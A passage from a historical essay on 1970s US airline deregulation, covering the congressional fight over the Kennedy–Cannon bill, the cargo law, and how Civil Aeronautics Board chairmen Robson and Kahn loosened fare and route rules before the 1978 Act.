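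Kennedy introduced his own bill in May 1976, with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors, and Cannon followed with one in September. In 1977 they combined the two as S. 689. Kennedy now had the support of Cannon, the chairman whose jurisdiction he had intruded on, and the bill could go through the committee that normally handled aviation.

### Who supported reform, and why

The Ad Hoc Committee for Airline Regulatory Reform brought together groups that agreed on little else. According to Reason's *Washington Watch*, the committee's members included the citizens' lobby Common Cause, Nader's Public Citizen, the retailer Sears Roebuck, the National Association of Counties and the American Conservative Union. Liberals saw a way to lower prices for consumers, while conservatives wanted managers to make business decisions and welcomed a chance to attack regulation in general. Schiller traces some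 of the liberal support to the New Left and the counterculture of the 1960s, whose writers had distrusted bureaucracy as much as big business.

Economists inside the government kept making the case for reform from one administration to the next. George Douglas and James Miller, whose study had explained the half-empty planes, both worked for the Ford administration. Breyer described a bipartisan circle of officials and scholars centred on the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. Members of the circle knew one another well enough that a Harvard professor working for Kennedy could prepare testimony with a Republican official.

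Inflation gave politicians a reason to support airline reform, which seemed likely to lower sharply rising fares without new public spending. In *Airline Deregulation Legislation Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) welcomed the Senate's vote as "an important step in the fight against inflation".

### Who opposed it

Most trunk carriers wanted to keep the existing law or change it slowly. *Airlines fly different directions on deregulation* (1977) gives extracts from their Senate testimony that spring. The president of TWA asked for more time and suggested letting airlines raise or lower fares by up to 15 per cent a year in the meantime. The chairman of National said the present law was sound. Frank Borman of Eastern wanted change but warned that these bills could produce "another railroad industry", with old equipment and a few powerful companies. Reformers also used the railways as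 a warning. Barnum, who had worked on the rescue of six bankrupt railways, blamed regulation for their collapse.

Casey's main argument was that airlines would struggle to borrow while the law was uncertain. He said five insurance companies that used to finance at least 85 per cent of the country's airliners would no longer do so. American Airlines needed $2.5 billion over eight years for aircraft, plus $1.4 billion because of new noise rules. Lenders also worried that route certificates would lose their value if anyone could fly the same routes. Airports were worried too, because they relied on long leases with airlines to pay for improvements. American's directors had just objected to a $46 million airport lease because they could not be sure the airline would still be serving the city.

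John Robson, who had recently left the Board's chairmanship, replied that airlines had only once in twenty-five years earned the 12 per cent return the Board allowed. Regulation had not made them very attractive to investors. Casey also admitted that American had raised money that spring from forty-three smaller insurers. His complaint about uncertainty was reasonable, but it was also a reason for Congress to decide quickly. Casey himself said that passing some legislation mattered most.

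Regional airlines feared the trunk carriers more than they feared newcomers. Their association asked Congress to begin reform with the busiest routes and protect smaller markets from incoming competitors. Edwin Colodny, the head of Allegheny Airlines, said he would bar American, United, Northwest and Delta from adding any route miles for at least five years. Some small towns expected to lose flights, but Carter claimed the support of small towns, mayors and governors, so local opinion was probably divided.

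The unions expected new airlines with cheaper labour to undercut their members. The machinists' union said it could accept responsible reform but not this bill. Matsunaga (1977), in *Airline Reform*, recommended to the Senate a speech that Daniel Inouye, his fellow senator from Hawaii, had given to the pilots' union. The speech's title referred to improvements within the present regulatory structure. The pilots had much to lose, yet their union employed no full-time lobbyists. The economist Gary McDonnell, whom Henderson cites, suggested that the unions may have expected the airlines to lobby for them.

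### United's exception

United, the largest airline, broke with the others. Henderson says it endorsed deregulation in 1975 and complained that the Board had given it almost no new routes for eight years. The Board tended to award routes so that each established airline kept a reasonable share of the market, and United received few because it already had a fifth. Under deregulation, United could expect to lose some protection on its existing routes but gain the freedom to expand, and it had more money to do so than most of its rivals. Colodny's wish to hold United back for five years suggests that competitors saw the same advantage.

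The date when United began to support reform is less certain. Barnum remembered its president, Richard Ferris, as an opponent who was "eventually less adamant", which suggests a slower change. Either way, Congress no longer faced an industry united against reform. Robert Six of Continental also backed reform early, and others changed their positions as the Board loosened its rules in 1978.

### Air cargo goes first

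Federal Express had built its business on the Board's exemption for small aircraft. As its traffic grew, it had to fly pairs of small jets side by side between Memphis and its busiest destinations. The company asked to replace each pair with one larger jet, and the Board refused. The company's founder, Fred Smith, then took the case to Congress with a postcard campaign.

Barnum could not give Smith full support at the first House hearing. The administration had authorised him to back complete cargo deregulation only if Flying Tigers, the largest all-cargo airline, agreed. He met two of its executives the night before but failed to persuade them.

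Congress passed a separate cargo law in November 1977. It first let existing operators such as Federal Express and Flying Tigers into the new system, and a year later opened the business to any company that was fit, willing and able. This gave established companies a head start, which probably made the law easier to accept. Federal Express and Flying Tigers both did very well under it, according to FindLaw.

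The cargo law served as a short trial for passenger deregulation. The Senate voted on the passenger bill five months later, and the cargo law's one-year wait for new airlines had not ended when Carter signed that bill. Congress had therefore seen how existing cargo airlines used their freedom, but not the effects of open entry.

### The passenger bill in committee

The Senate Commerce Committee rewrote the Kennedy–Cannon bill over eighteen drafting sessions and approved it by 11 votes to 2 on 27 October 1977. The revised bill, which the Heritage Foundation described in detail, differed from Ford's bill mainly in how it opened routes and what it promised small towns.

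| | Ford bill, 1975 | Senate committee bill, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Fare cuts allowed | 20 per cent in the first year, 40 in the second, then down to direct cost | 35 per cent below a standard industry fare |
| Fare rises allowed | 10 per cent a year | 5 per cent above the standard fare |
| Automatic expansion | From 1981, about 5 per cent a year for large airlines and 10 for smaller ones | One new route a year from 1979, two from 1981 |
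| Small towns | Existing subsidies continue | Guaranteed minimum service until July 1988 |

Several of the committee's provisions addressed the objections of particular opponents. Towns that already had flights would keep at least two round trips a day, five days a week. Smaller airlines, but not the five largest, would get temporary limits on how many of their routes competitors could enter. Employees with four years' service could claim up to three years of compensation if their airline went bankrupt or laid off much of its workforce. Kennedy had said earlier in 1977 that the bill contained no such protection for workers, so the committee evidently added it during drafting.

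### The votes of 1978

In mid-1977, Reason reported that undecided senators were receiving floods of letters against reform and hardly any in favour. The Senate nevertheless passed the bill by 83 votes to 9 on 19 April 1978, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 763* (1978). Earlier that day, Voteview records, the Senate had voted 72 to 21 against a proposal by George McGovern of South Dakota to make automatic route entry an experiment ending in June 1985. Kennedy then strengthened the bill with an amendment, adopted by 69 to 23 according to Voteview, that required the Board to authorise a new service unless it found the service inconsistent with the public convenience and necessity. The committee's version had left applicants to prove that the service was consistent.

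The House passed its own version on 21 September by 363 votes to 8, according to Voteview. That version included the sunset clause for the Board, which Representative Elliott Levitas had added. Breyer thought the bill passed so easily because the Board had already begun to loosen its rules, and politicians could see fares falling while airline profits rose.

Even with these majorities, the bill nearly stalled over aircraft noise. A joint committee, called a conference, had to reconcile the House and Senate versions. Cannon and Harold "Bizz" Johnson, who chaired the House transport committee, refused to start the conference until Carter promised to sign a separate bill on airport and aircraft noise. The House version of that bill would have diverted a quarter of the 8 per cent tax on air tickets to help airlines meet noise standards. Moore and Eizenstat (1978) set out the problem for Carter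 on 27 September in *Airline deregulation and noise meeting*. His budget office and economic advisers wanted him to refuse, because if he agreed, other industries might ask for federal money to meet environmental rules.

Moore and Eizenstat, two of Carter's senior aides, recommended a bargain in which Carter would agree to sign an acceptable noise bill if the chairmen finished the deregulation conference the following week, without waiting for the noise bill to pass. Not waiting was important because the noise bill was controversial in the Senate. Carter accepted the bargain.

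Both chambers approved the final text on 14 October, with the House voting 356 to 6, according to Voteview. Carter signed it ten days later. The noise bill failed when the House and Senate could not agree on it. Carter kept his promise in the next Congress by signing a noise law in 1980.

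## Did the Board's leaders ask for its abolition, or only for looser rules?

Popular accounts often credit the Board's leaders with closing their own agency. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly article *Elizabeth Bailey*, for example, Bailey and Alfred Kahn "orchestrated the superannuated agency's demise". John Robson, who chaired the Board before Kahn, similarly wrote in the policy magazine Regulation (1998) that during his term, in April 1976, the Board announced unanimous support for deregulation, "thereby triggering its own abolition".

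While Congress was still debating the law, the Board's leaders asked for less than abolition. They could have proposed less control over domestic routes and fares, no control over them, or no Board at all. Someone who wanted looser fare rules might still want the Board to decide which airlines could fly. Even someone who wanted to end all control over domestic routes and fares might want to keep the Board, because it also paid subsidies, reviewed mergers and dealt with international flights.

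### Timm and the freeze on new routes

Robert Timm, who became chairman in March 1973, wanted more control. He believed airlines should earn a 12 per cent return and opposed fare cuts that might prevent it. Timm was a former Republican legislator from Washington state who had chaired the state's utilities commission. The Senate considered his nomination to the Board on 16 December 1970, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Nominations 1970* (1970).

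The freeze on new routes began under his predecessor, Secor Browne. Samuel writes in *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989*, a journalist's history of deregulation, that the airlines had ordered too many wide-body jets just before a recession. Browne protected them by refusing even to hold hearings on applications for new routes. The Board also encouraged competing airlines to agree to cut flights on four major transcontinental routes.

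When the economy recovered, Timm tried to make the freeze permanent. He used the 1973 oil embargo to justify further cuts in flights, and his Board approved large fare increases. It also proposed tighter rules for charter flights, apparently to help TWA and Pan American. Samuel quotes a 1973 New York Times article that said airline executives considered Timm the "best thing that happened since the invention of the jet engine".

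In August 1974, the Washington Star reported that Timm had taken an expenses-paid trip to the Bahamas with executives from several airlines and an aircraft manufacturer. President Ford did not keep him as chairman for 1975, and late that year asked him to resign from the Board. Samuel thinks Timm and his allies deserve some credit for deregulation, because their enthusiasm for protecting the industry discredited the system.

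### The special staff report of July 1975

As one of his last acts as chairman, Timm set up a staff group to study whether deregulation or the existing system would better serve consumers and the industry. He told its members to work "without preconception or prejudice". Timm was under attack for being too close to the airlines, which gave him good reason to want an independent inquiry and may explain the broad instructions.

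The group was likely from the start to write a critical report. Its leader, Roy Pulsifer, was one of the Board's sharpest internal critics. He was a lawyer by training who had learned the economics of airline regulation by reading, and he kept a picture of the free-market economist Milton Friedman on his desk. The Board let him choose the other four members, and he picked Lucile Keyes as his deputy. Her 1951 book was one of the earliest economic attacks on airline regulation.

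The group worked for about six months, into the start of Robson's chairmanship. Its report, the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Regulatory reform, report of C.A.B. special staff* (1975), was 454 pages long. A law journal reprinted the main points as *Report of the CAB Special Staff on Regulatory Reform* (1975).

Pulsifer's group concluded that nothing about the costs of air travel or the demand for it justified three of the Board's main controls: the limits on entry that protected existing airlines, the limits on leaving a route, and the setting of fares as if airlines were public utilities. The group found that the system raised costs and fares, discouraged people from flying, gave passengers little choice of price and quality, and made airlines slow to respond when demand changed.

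Samuel writes that the group proposed phasing out the Board's activities by legislation over three to five years. His wording could mean closing the agency, but the conclusion he quotes covers only entry, exit and prices, not subsidies, mergers or international routes, which some part of government would still have had to handle. The group clearly wanted to end the Board's central powers by about 1980, but it is much less certain that it wanted to abolish the Board itself.

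Even so, the staff wanted faster change than the president did. A White House (1975) memorandum of 7 October described Ford's bill as removing the restrictions in existing certificates within five years, and only then allowing "a limited amount of entry into new markets". But the staff could not commit the Board's five members, who did not agree on a position until the following spring.

### How Robson won over the other members

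Robson, who became chairman in April 1975, was a lawyer, as was Pulsifer. Economists had supplied most of the case against regulation, but none led the Board until 1977.

According to Samuel, Robson became a strong believer in deregulation within a couple of months. Many of his complaints were about procedure. In his 1998 article in Regulation, he compared the Board's hearings to a Hollywood set that made its decisions look scientific and judicial. He wrote that members often based a decision on precedent or politics, and the staff then struggled to write an order that gave a plausible reason for it. The Board also spent time on questions such as whether employees of two affiliated airlines could wear similar uniforms.

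Robson waited before announcing his views. He had a larger staff group review Pulsifer's report and asked a committee of the Board's bureau directors to make its own assessment of regulation. Both largely agreed with Pulsifer. After he retired, Robson said he had planned to use the staff to build support for deregulation inside the agency and "to attack the other board members from within".

The other members included long-standing supporters of regulation, yet the vote was unanimous. Robson attributed this to persuasion, loyalty to the chairman, fear of political retribution, pressure from the professional staff, and a wish to put the Board back in a leading role. Some members also believed that Congress and the airlines would never let deregulation happen. Those members could support it without expecting to lose their powers, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that all five wanted the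 system to end.

### What Robson asked Congress for in 1976

The Senate aviation subcommittee opened its hearings on the Ford bill on 6 April 1976, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Regulatory reform in air transportation* (1976). A news item of 9 April, later reprinted in Aviation Week's *Aviation Daily History*, reported that Robson wanted to substantially reduce the Board's control over entry, exit and pricing, but said the change must be gradual. He said the Ford bill "has proposed too much change in too short a time".

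Robson was asking for slower change than the Ford bill proposed, and even that bill would have kept the Board. Robson's own special staff had also recommended faster change nine months earlier.

Even so, Samuel reports that journalists called his testimony a bombshell and that, according to witnesses, Senator Cannon's jaw dropped. Cannon had dismissed deregulation as "ivory tower theorizing" and relied on the Board for a practical view. He might have expected its chairman to defend the law, so even a proposal to reduce the Board's powers gradually was startling.

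In June 1976, Cannon and Senator Pearson introduced "by request" a bill the Board had drafted. In January 1978, the Heritage Foundation called it "a limited reform bill". The draft is the best evidence of what the Board wanted at that point, because it was a formal request to Congress rather than one member's opinion.

### The cargo proposal

Robson went much further on cargo. On 8 December 1975, eight months into his chairmanship, the Board had turned down Federal Express's request to use larger aircraft. One of its reasons, according to testimony in the House Committee on Public Works and Transportation's *To Broaden the Power of the Civil Aeronautics Board to Grant Relief* (1976), was that it lacked the legal power to approve the request. Its members read earlier court decisions as preventing them from exempting large cargo operations from the certificate rules.

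In June 1976, the Board proposed that Congress separate cargo from passenger service and deregulate cargo almost completely. Under the plan, as Bailey describes it in her later history, existing all-cargo airlines could fly anywhere at once, and new companies could enter a year later. Any rate would be lawful unless it was unjustly discriminatory or predatory, meaning low enough to drive out competitors. The plan went further than what Kennedy or the Ford administration was then offering, and Congress adopted the same two-stage entry in its 1977 cargo law.

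The administration had caught up by the House hearing that August, where John Barnum of the Department of Transportation opposed a bill that would have let the Board exempt Federal Express alone. He argued that other cargo airlines deserved the same freedom and that a later Board might refuse it to them. He wanted comprehensive reform and saw little need to test whether a new service would harm existing airlines.

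But Barnum still assumed that the Board would continue to exist. He suggested that new cargo airlines might simply register with it and show proof of insurance. So an official could propose ending nearly all economic control over part of the industry and still expect the agency to survive.

### Robson's views after he left

By the summer of 1977 Robson had left the Board and no longer needed its members' votes. In the public debate that Kennedy and colleagues published, he said he wanted to reduce the Board's powers and had for several years. He mainly argued that two airlines on a protected route had no reason to compete on price, because no other airline could join them "without going through agonies at the CAB".

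He thought this explained why passengers had gained so little from the jet engine. Jets had made airlines far more productive, but the airlines had used up most of the gains by running too many flights. He dismissed the fear that open entry would lead to ruinous competition. He pointed out that nobody needs permission to open a drugstore, but people still open one only where they think it will make money. He said the airlines "would not expire" if the Board took its hand from their necks.

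A member of the audience then asked whether it was time to abolish the Board gradually. Robson answered that he and other reformers "would not argue the basic point that times have changed". He said that any need for regulation that had existed in 1938 had passed, and that the law should reflect that.

This came close to saying that the Board should have no control over routes and fares, and it went well beyond his April 1976 testimony. He may have changed his mind, or he may have said less in 1976 than he believed to keep his colleagues with him. His later account of working on them "from within" makes the second explanation plausible. But he did not take up the suggestion of closing the Board. He supported a reform bill that was before the Senate, so he still had a reason to avoid sounding extreme.

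Robson's 1998 claim does not contradict this, because he wrote that the Board's declaration led to its abolition, not that the members intended that result. He was also writing to oppose new federal rules on airline competition, and a story about regulators who had voted themselves out of existence suited his argument. He was in a position to know how he persuaded the members, so his recollections are more useful on that than on what they were asking for.

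### How Kahn changed his mind

Kahn was an economist at Cornell University and wrote *The Economics of Regulation*, a widely used textbook. From 1974 he chaired the New York Public Service Commission, which regulated electricity, gas, telephones and water. Susan Dudley, a former federal official, interviewed him in July 2010, six months before he died, and published his answers in *Regulation* (2011).

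Kahn testified at Kennedy's hearings in 1975, but Dudley writes that he did not advocate deregulation at the time. Kahn recalled telling the subcommittee that if regulators suppress one kind of competition, another will replace it. He repeated a joke about a businessman who is happy to have an empty seat for his hat until he learns that he is paying for the seat.

Kahn was reluctant to take the chairmanship in 1977. He was not sure airlines could survive unregulated competition, and he had some sympathy for using profits from busy routes to support quiet ones. He also did not much want to encourage more flying during an energy shortage. He would rather have run the Federal Communications Commission, and he suggested swapping jobs with the man Carter had chosen for it. Carter persuaded him by explaining that regulatory reform would start with the airlines.

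"I didn't set out to deregulate," Kahn told Dudley. He came to the Board wanting prices to reflect marginal cost, the extra cost of serving one more customer. If a plane is about to leave with empty seats, one more passenger costs the airline very little, so a cheap ticket makes sense. A regulator can apply this principle when it sets or approves prices, and Kahn described his original aim as "regulatory". He began with the rules on bumping, when an airline turns away ticketed passengers because it oversold the flight.

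Kahn's words from 1978 support his recollection, though people sometimes make their past views sound more open-minded than they were. In a lecture to economists that August, two months before the deregulation law passed, he called himself a "practitioner of regulation" who had spent four years applying textbook principles. But he had also begun to sound like a deregulator by then, and Time called him an "impassioned deregulator" when he left the Board that autumn.

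Several experiences moved him in that direction. He had not expected the Board's decisions to be so petty. An airline once called him in the middle of the night to ask whether the Board had approved its application to carry sheep to England, which was urgent because the sheep were in heat. He compared regulators to the Dutch boy at the dike, who plugs one leak after another until he runs out of fingers.

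A dispute over Chicago's Midway Airport shows why partial reform was difficult. Small companies that wanted to start flights there asked for two years without competition so they could establish themselves. Kahn was inclined to agree, but his staff were against it, and he turned the companies down. If he had granted their request, the Board would have been protecting newcomers much as it had protected the trunk carriers, and would have had to decide who deserved protection and for how long.

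The two chairmen disagreed about pace. Robson told the Senate in 1976 that change must be gradual, while Kahn eventually concluded that reform "gets worse if you go slow" and that "you can't manage the process". Kahn called this change of mind a "gradual revelation" and did not date it, but it probably happened during his sixteen months at the Board, between June 1977 and October 1978.

Kahn's conclusion was about how quickly to end control of routes and fares, and left open whether the Board should survive. Samuel says that Kahn opposed the sunset clause because he feared it would keep the bill from passing. If so, Kahn, who is most often credited with closing the Board, argued against the provision that closed it. But Samuel was writing about eleven years later and cites no statement by Kahn. Even if Samuel is right, opposing the clause for that reason doesn't show that Kahn wanted to keep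 the Board.

### Bailey and the senior staff

Carter nominated Elizabeth Bailey to Robson's seat in 1977. She had started at Bell Laboratories as a computer programmer in 1960 and earned a doctorate in economics from Princeton in 1972, according to the American Presidency Project. Econlib's *Betsy Bailey RIP* says she filled one of the Republican places.

Kahn already knew Bailey's work from years earlier, when he and two other economists advised AT&T, the telephone company that owned Bell Laboratories. In *Interview of Elizabeth Bailey* (Willig 2010), she recalls presenting research to them on how regulation distorted companies' decisions. Their approval helped persuade her managers to support her doctorate. At the Board, she kept a desk sign that read "I'm Tougher Than I Look" on one side and "P=MC" on the other, meaning that price should equal marginal cost.

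When Carter appointed her, Bailey told the New York Times that "we should rely more on market forces" to determine fares and services. In 2010, she described the job more dramatically, as freeing the industry "from the tentacles of restrictive government regulation". Neither statement is about closing the Board. In the first, she was asking for less control. The second suggests she wanted almost none, but she made it after the Board had been abolished.

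Kahn also changed the senior staff. In the Miller Center's *Interview with Alfred E. Kahn* (2006), recorded in December 1981, he said he had warned every division chief that he might want to bring in someone of his own. He joked that when a lawyer told him he could not do something, he "got a new lawyer". He brought in Dennis Rapp, an experienced administrator from the New York commission, as the Board's managing director.

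Darius Gaskins became chief economist, and Philip Bakes came from a congressional staff to be general counsel. Michael Levine, whose 1965 article had drawn attention to California's low fares, also joined the senior staff. Kahn told Dudley that his staff had helped change his thinking. The Midway case supports his account, since the staff opposed a compromise he was ready to accept.

Rapp remembered the winter of 1977–78 as a time to "get down to the business of regulatory reform". Kahn had been attending meetings of a White House group on inflation, and Rapp advised him to stop and concentrate on airlines. By then the Board was also making large changes under its existing law.

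### Who supported what, and when

| | Less control of domestic routes and fares | No control of them | No Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm | Opposed; sought more control, 1973–74 | Opposed | No known statement |
| Special staff | July 1975 | July 1975, within three to five years | Not established |
| Robson | April 1976 | Cargo, with minor exceptions, June 1976; close to it for passengers, 1977 | Did not take up the idea when asked, 1977 |
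| Kahn | From 1977 | By 1978, on his later account | Opposed the sunset clause, according to Samuel; no known statement of his own |
| Bailey | 1977 | Suggested only in a 2010 interview | No known statement |

The last column contains no request to close the Board. Private conversations could have gone further, especially among Pulsifer's group and Kahn's senior staff. The day after he signed the deregulation law, Carter wrote to the Board's members and staff that "the Board and I have strongly supported" it (Carter 1978, *Civil Aeronautics Board Letter on the Resignation of Alfred E. Kahn*). But the Board could have supported the law for its main purpose without having asked for every clause.

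### What presidents did through appointments

The Board's change of direction also depended on who appointed its leaders. Ford's staff were already drafting a reform bill when he replaced Timm with Robson.

Ford also tried to persuade the commissioners already in office. In July 1975 he invited the members of all the independent regulatory agencies to a ninety-minute meeting at the White House. *Meeting with the Commissioners of the Independent Regulatory Agencies* (Hills, 1975), a briefing paper, gave its purpose as to discuss his reform programme and enlist their support. In remarks held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, he told regulators that competition in quality and price was "the best consumer protection".

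Carter went further by choosing an economist, Kahn, as chairman. He announced the nomination on 19 May 1977 (Carter, *Civil Aeronautics Board Nomination*, 1977), then gave Robson's seat to Bailey. According to Samuel, Kahn inherited a Board that already favoured deregulation, so Carter was strengthening a policy that had begun under Ford.

Carter's later nominees had other backgrounds. In August 1978, senators considered the nomination of Gloria Schaffer, a Democrat from Connecticut, according to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Nomination-Civil Aeronautics Board* (1978). A month later, Carter nominated Marvin Cohen, a lawyer from Tucson. Cohen's papers for the U.S. Senate show that he had led a citizens' group advising Arizona's utility regulator on rates. After Kahn left in October to become Carter's adviser on inflation, Bailey was the only economist on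 the Board.

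## How did the Board loosen its own rules before the law changed?

Between 1975 and October 1978, the Board gave passenger airlines more freedom over fares and routes under the law it already had. This kind of change is called administrative deregulation. The 1938 Act gave the Board's members wide discretion. Earlier members had mostly used it to protect established airlines, but under Robson and Kahn the Board used it to let in competition.

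In the 1977 debate that Kennedy and colleagues published, Edwin Colodny, an executive at Allegheny Airlines, argued that the existing law already allowed the Board to loosen its rules. He said there was "nothing wrong with the statute" and blamed the way the Board had administered it. More competition and experiments with fares, he said, did not require "drastic legislative surgery". Colodny was arguing against Kennedy's bill. Over the next year the Board did much of what he described, and probably went further than he wanted.

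### Charters and discount fares

Robson's Board began by relaxing the rules that had kept charter companies from competing too directly with scheduled airlines. One of Robson's last acts as chairman was to admit Skytrain, the cheap transatlantic service that Freddie Laker had been trying to start since before Kennedy's 1974 hearing. Kahn told Regulation that he regretted this because he had wanted to admit Skytrain himself. By July 1978, when an airline sought an exemption to fly charters, the Board's general policy was to ignore a rival's complaint about lost traffic unless the loss threatened the rival's ability to meet its certificate obligations.

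The scheduled airlines also had reason to want cheaper fares, because nearly half their seats were empty. Some asked the Board for permission to discount. American introduced a "super-saver" 45 per cent below its normal fare, and its president, Albert Casey, pointed out that this had needed no new regulation. Kennedy mocked the fare's conditions, joking that a passenger had to leave on Friday the twenty-first, wear a green tie and fly back three weeks from the following Sunday.

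The conditions were meant to protect the airlines' revenue from full-fare passengers. Suppose a flight has 120 seats and 60 passengers who each pay $50. If the airline sells 30 of the empty seats at $30, it collects another $900 at almost no extra cost. But it loses $20 for every existing passenger who switches to the cheap fare, so the gain disappears if 45 of them switch. Restrictions on when people could leave and return made the discount useless to most business travellers, who kept paying the full fare.

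Kahn approved more of these discounts, known as "peanuts" fares. His friend Irwin Stelzer sent him a formal complaint about sitting beside an unwashed "hippie" who had undoubtedly paid much less. Kahn replied that the Board was waiting to hear from the hippie before taking any action.

The Board then moved from approving discounts one at a time to approving them in bulk. According to Bailey, it asked airlines to explain why up to 35 per cent of fares should not be sold at rates that would fill empty seats at quiet times. This was a step towards a fare-flexibility zone, a range within which an airline can set a fare without justifying it. The Senate committee's bill of October 1977 already contained such a zone.

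Kahn's team let airlines cut fares before it let them raise fares. Bailey explained that travellers would benefit at once and that airlines would too, "in the short run at least", because they would be filling empty seats. The team hoped that early success would make Congress more comfortable about passing the bill. If it had allowed increases first, opponents could have cited price rises when inflation was already high.

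On the night of the Senate vote, Carter (1978) said in *Airline Deregulation Legislation* that many airlines had already begun to reduce fares, and he attributed the cuts to the expectation of a new law. The Board deserves some of the credit, since airlines still had to file every fare with it and it could have suspended the low fares, as it had in January 1975.

### How show-cause orders reversed the burden of proof

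In an ordinary route case, the applicant had the burden of proof, and its rivals gained from every month of delay. With a show-cause order, the Board instead announced what it intended to do, and objectors had to explain why it should not. If they could not, the decision took effect without a full hearing.

Piedmont, a local service airline, asked the Board for permission to fly to Boston. According to Owens (1978), in *Aviation*, the Board's order of 14 April 1978 proposed to grant it unless someone showed a substantial probability that the service would be "seriously harmful to the domestic air transportation system". Losses to Piedmont's own shareholders did not count as harm, and neither did traffic that Piedmont took from other airlines, unless the damage would stop an airline from meeting its certificate obligations or end essential flights that nobody would replace.

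Piedmont had to show only that the new service could plausibly succeed. The Board said it would refuse a plan only if it was "clearly and patently impractical" economically. It confirmed the award on 17 August, four months after the first order.

The Board offered Piedmont permissive authority, a right to fly a route with no duty to do so. A traditional certificate obliged an airline to serve the route, so the Board had a reason to ask whether the airline could make money on it before granting the certificate. With permissive authority, the airline could try the route and leave if it had misjudged demand.

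The Board used the same procedure against price-fixing on international routes. Since 1946 it had given antitrust immunity to the conferences where members of the International Air Transport Association agreed on common fares. The Board was still approving these fares in 1978. Its *International Air Transport Association* (1978) records a staff decision on 4 January to accept fare increases in Asia that the members had negotiated at Cannes.

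On 9 June the Board ordered the airlines to show cause why it should not withdraw its approval of the conferences altogether. A majority of its members reasoned that the Board had accepted the conferences in 1946 as a substitute for the power to suspend unfair international fares, which Congress had since given it in 1972. Foreign airlines had also grown strong enough to compete on price. In Owens's account, the members went back to the original reason for a restriction and asked whether it still applied.

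### From one chosen winner to open entry

When several airlines wanted the same route, the Board had traditionally compared them and picked one, or occasionally two. Owens said this made route cases slow, expensive and complicated. Each applicant had to show that it was both competent and better than the others, and the losers had good reason to keep arguing.

Such a contest could grow quickly. For example, the intrastate airline PSA applied to fly from eleven Californian cities to Reno and Las Vegas. In October 1977 the Board opened proceedings to find out whether low fares could work on these routes, and eleven other airlines, including American, Delta, TWA and United, then applied for some or all of them.

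United asked the Civil Aeronautics Board to delay the case, arguing that the Board was already studying low fares in two others, about Chicago's Midway Airport and transcontinental routes, and that United had just filed low fares to Reno. The Board unanimously refused on 5 January 1978 because United's fares covered only three of the 22 routes and none to Las Vegas, and because the members wanted to examine a potential new interstate airline whose costs were already low. Another airline, Hughes Airwest, objected to adding four routes that others had proposed, saying nobody had shown a need for more flights on them. The Board added the routes, replying that it had opened the case to explore cheap service.

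The Board still had to decide how to choose among so many applicants. On 9 December 1977, in a case about flights linking Chicago, Albany, Syracuse and Boston, it announced that it would give weight to low fares. An airline could offer lower ordinary fares, off-peak discounts, or a cheaper service with more seats and fewer meals. The Board also suggested that an airline might keep its route only as long as it kept its prices down.

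This approach rewarded lower fares but left the Board heavily involved. Airlines would have had a reason to overpromise, and officials would have had to police their promises.

In the Oakland Service Case of 19 April 1978, the Board proposed to stop choosing among qualified airlines for flights from Oakland, California, to fifteen other places. It would hold one hearing to decide which routes needed new service and a second to decide which applicants were fit to fly. Then "every fit, willing, and able applicant" would receive permissive authority on each route where the Board had found a need. None would be eligible for subsidy, so taxpayers would not cover an airline's losses if a route proved unprofitable.

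By 25 July, in a case about Florida routes, the Board had largely stopped judging promises of low fares. It said it would rely on competition to determine both price and service, and would admit any fit applicant to ensure enough competition. Owens noted that this reversed a policy only seven months old. Kahn explained the reasoning when security analysts asked him which airlines would succeed without regulation. He answered that if he knew the most efficient arrangement, "I'd continue to regulate".

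The Board applied open entry to international routes where treaties permitted it. In a case about flights from Philadelphia to Bermuda, it skipped the usual hearing before an administrative law judge and gave permissive authority to all five applicants as soon as oral argument ended.

### The Chicago Midway case, from application to order

Kahn's team looked for places where open entry would meet little opposition. It chose airports with little service for the size of their metropolitan areas. Bailey's examples are Newark, Baltimore, San Jose and Midway. The Board asked airlines to show cause why any carrier should not be free to fly any route to or from such an airport. Open entry would bring the local community more flights and give airlines new opportunities. Established airlines probably also found newcomers less threatening at Midway than at O'Hare, Chicago's main airport.

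The Midway case had begun before Kahn arrived. According to a Southwest Airlines company history, the airline formed a subsidiary in December 1976 to fly from Midway to St Louis, Kansas City, Detroit, Minneapolis–St Paul, Pittsburgh and Cleveland. At the time, Southwest served only four cities, all in Texas.

Hearings on the application started thirteen months later, on 31 January 1978. The subsidiary proposed one-way fares of $25 off-peak and $40 at other times, up to 53 per cent below existing fares. It needed nine Boeing 737s and could not start before early 1979.

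The Board approved the application on 14 July. The case took nineteen months, and the airline spent thirteen of them waiting for a hearing. Southwest's history says that it flew through the process, which is true only of the months after that wait. Even so, nineteen months was much shorter than Continental's eight-year wait for the Denver to San Diego route.

Four weeks after winning, Southwest postponed the plan. Its president, Lamar Muse, had resigned during the case, and the postponement came on the day his successor took over. If the Board had chosen only Southwest, Chicago would have been left with an airline that had the right to fly but no plan to use it. Kahn had refused to give the first companies at Midway two years without competition, so others could still enter, and an independent company, Midway Airlines, later did.

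### New staff and public meetings

Kahn had learned from his time in New York that he should have been tougher about removing some of the people immediately under him, so he changed the Board's senior staff, including its lawyers. He relied on his chief assistant, Michael Roach. Bailey also counts Mary Schuman, of the White House domestic policy staff, as part of the team, so the Board's reformers had a close ally in the president's office.

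The Board opened its weekly meetings to the public under what it called "sunshine" rules, which made it harder to protect an airline for reasons that would sound bad in public. Kahn was used to open meetings because a state law had opened his New York commission's proceedings in his third year as a regulator there. He recalled that he loved the change, though his colleagues disliked it. He professed a lifelong belief in plain English and explained economics to reporters as if they were graduate students. In the Miller Center's *Alfred E. Kahn Oral History*, his later deputy Ron Lewis said that people who attended the meetings or heard Kahn speak immediately "perked up".

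Some career staff doubted the policy at first, but Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, described them as "ultimately convinced". He had been one of Kahn's senior aides, so he knew the staff well but also had a stake in believing that they had changed their minds. He gave no examples of officials who obstructed an order, though those who disagreed may have been deterred by what had happened to the lawyers.

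Levine went further and wrote that the Board "actively promoted" its own 1985 closure, citing Kahn's 1978 testimony to a House subcommittee. This conflicts with Samuel's report that Kahn opposed the sunset clause.

### Could the courts have stopped it?

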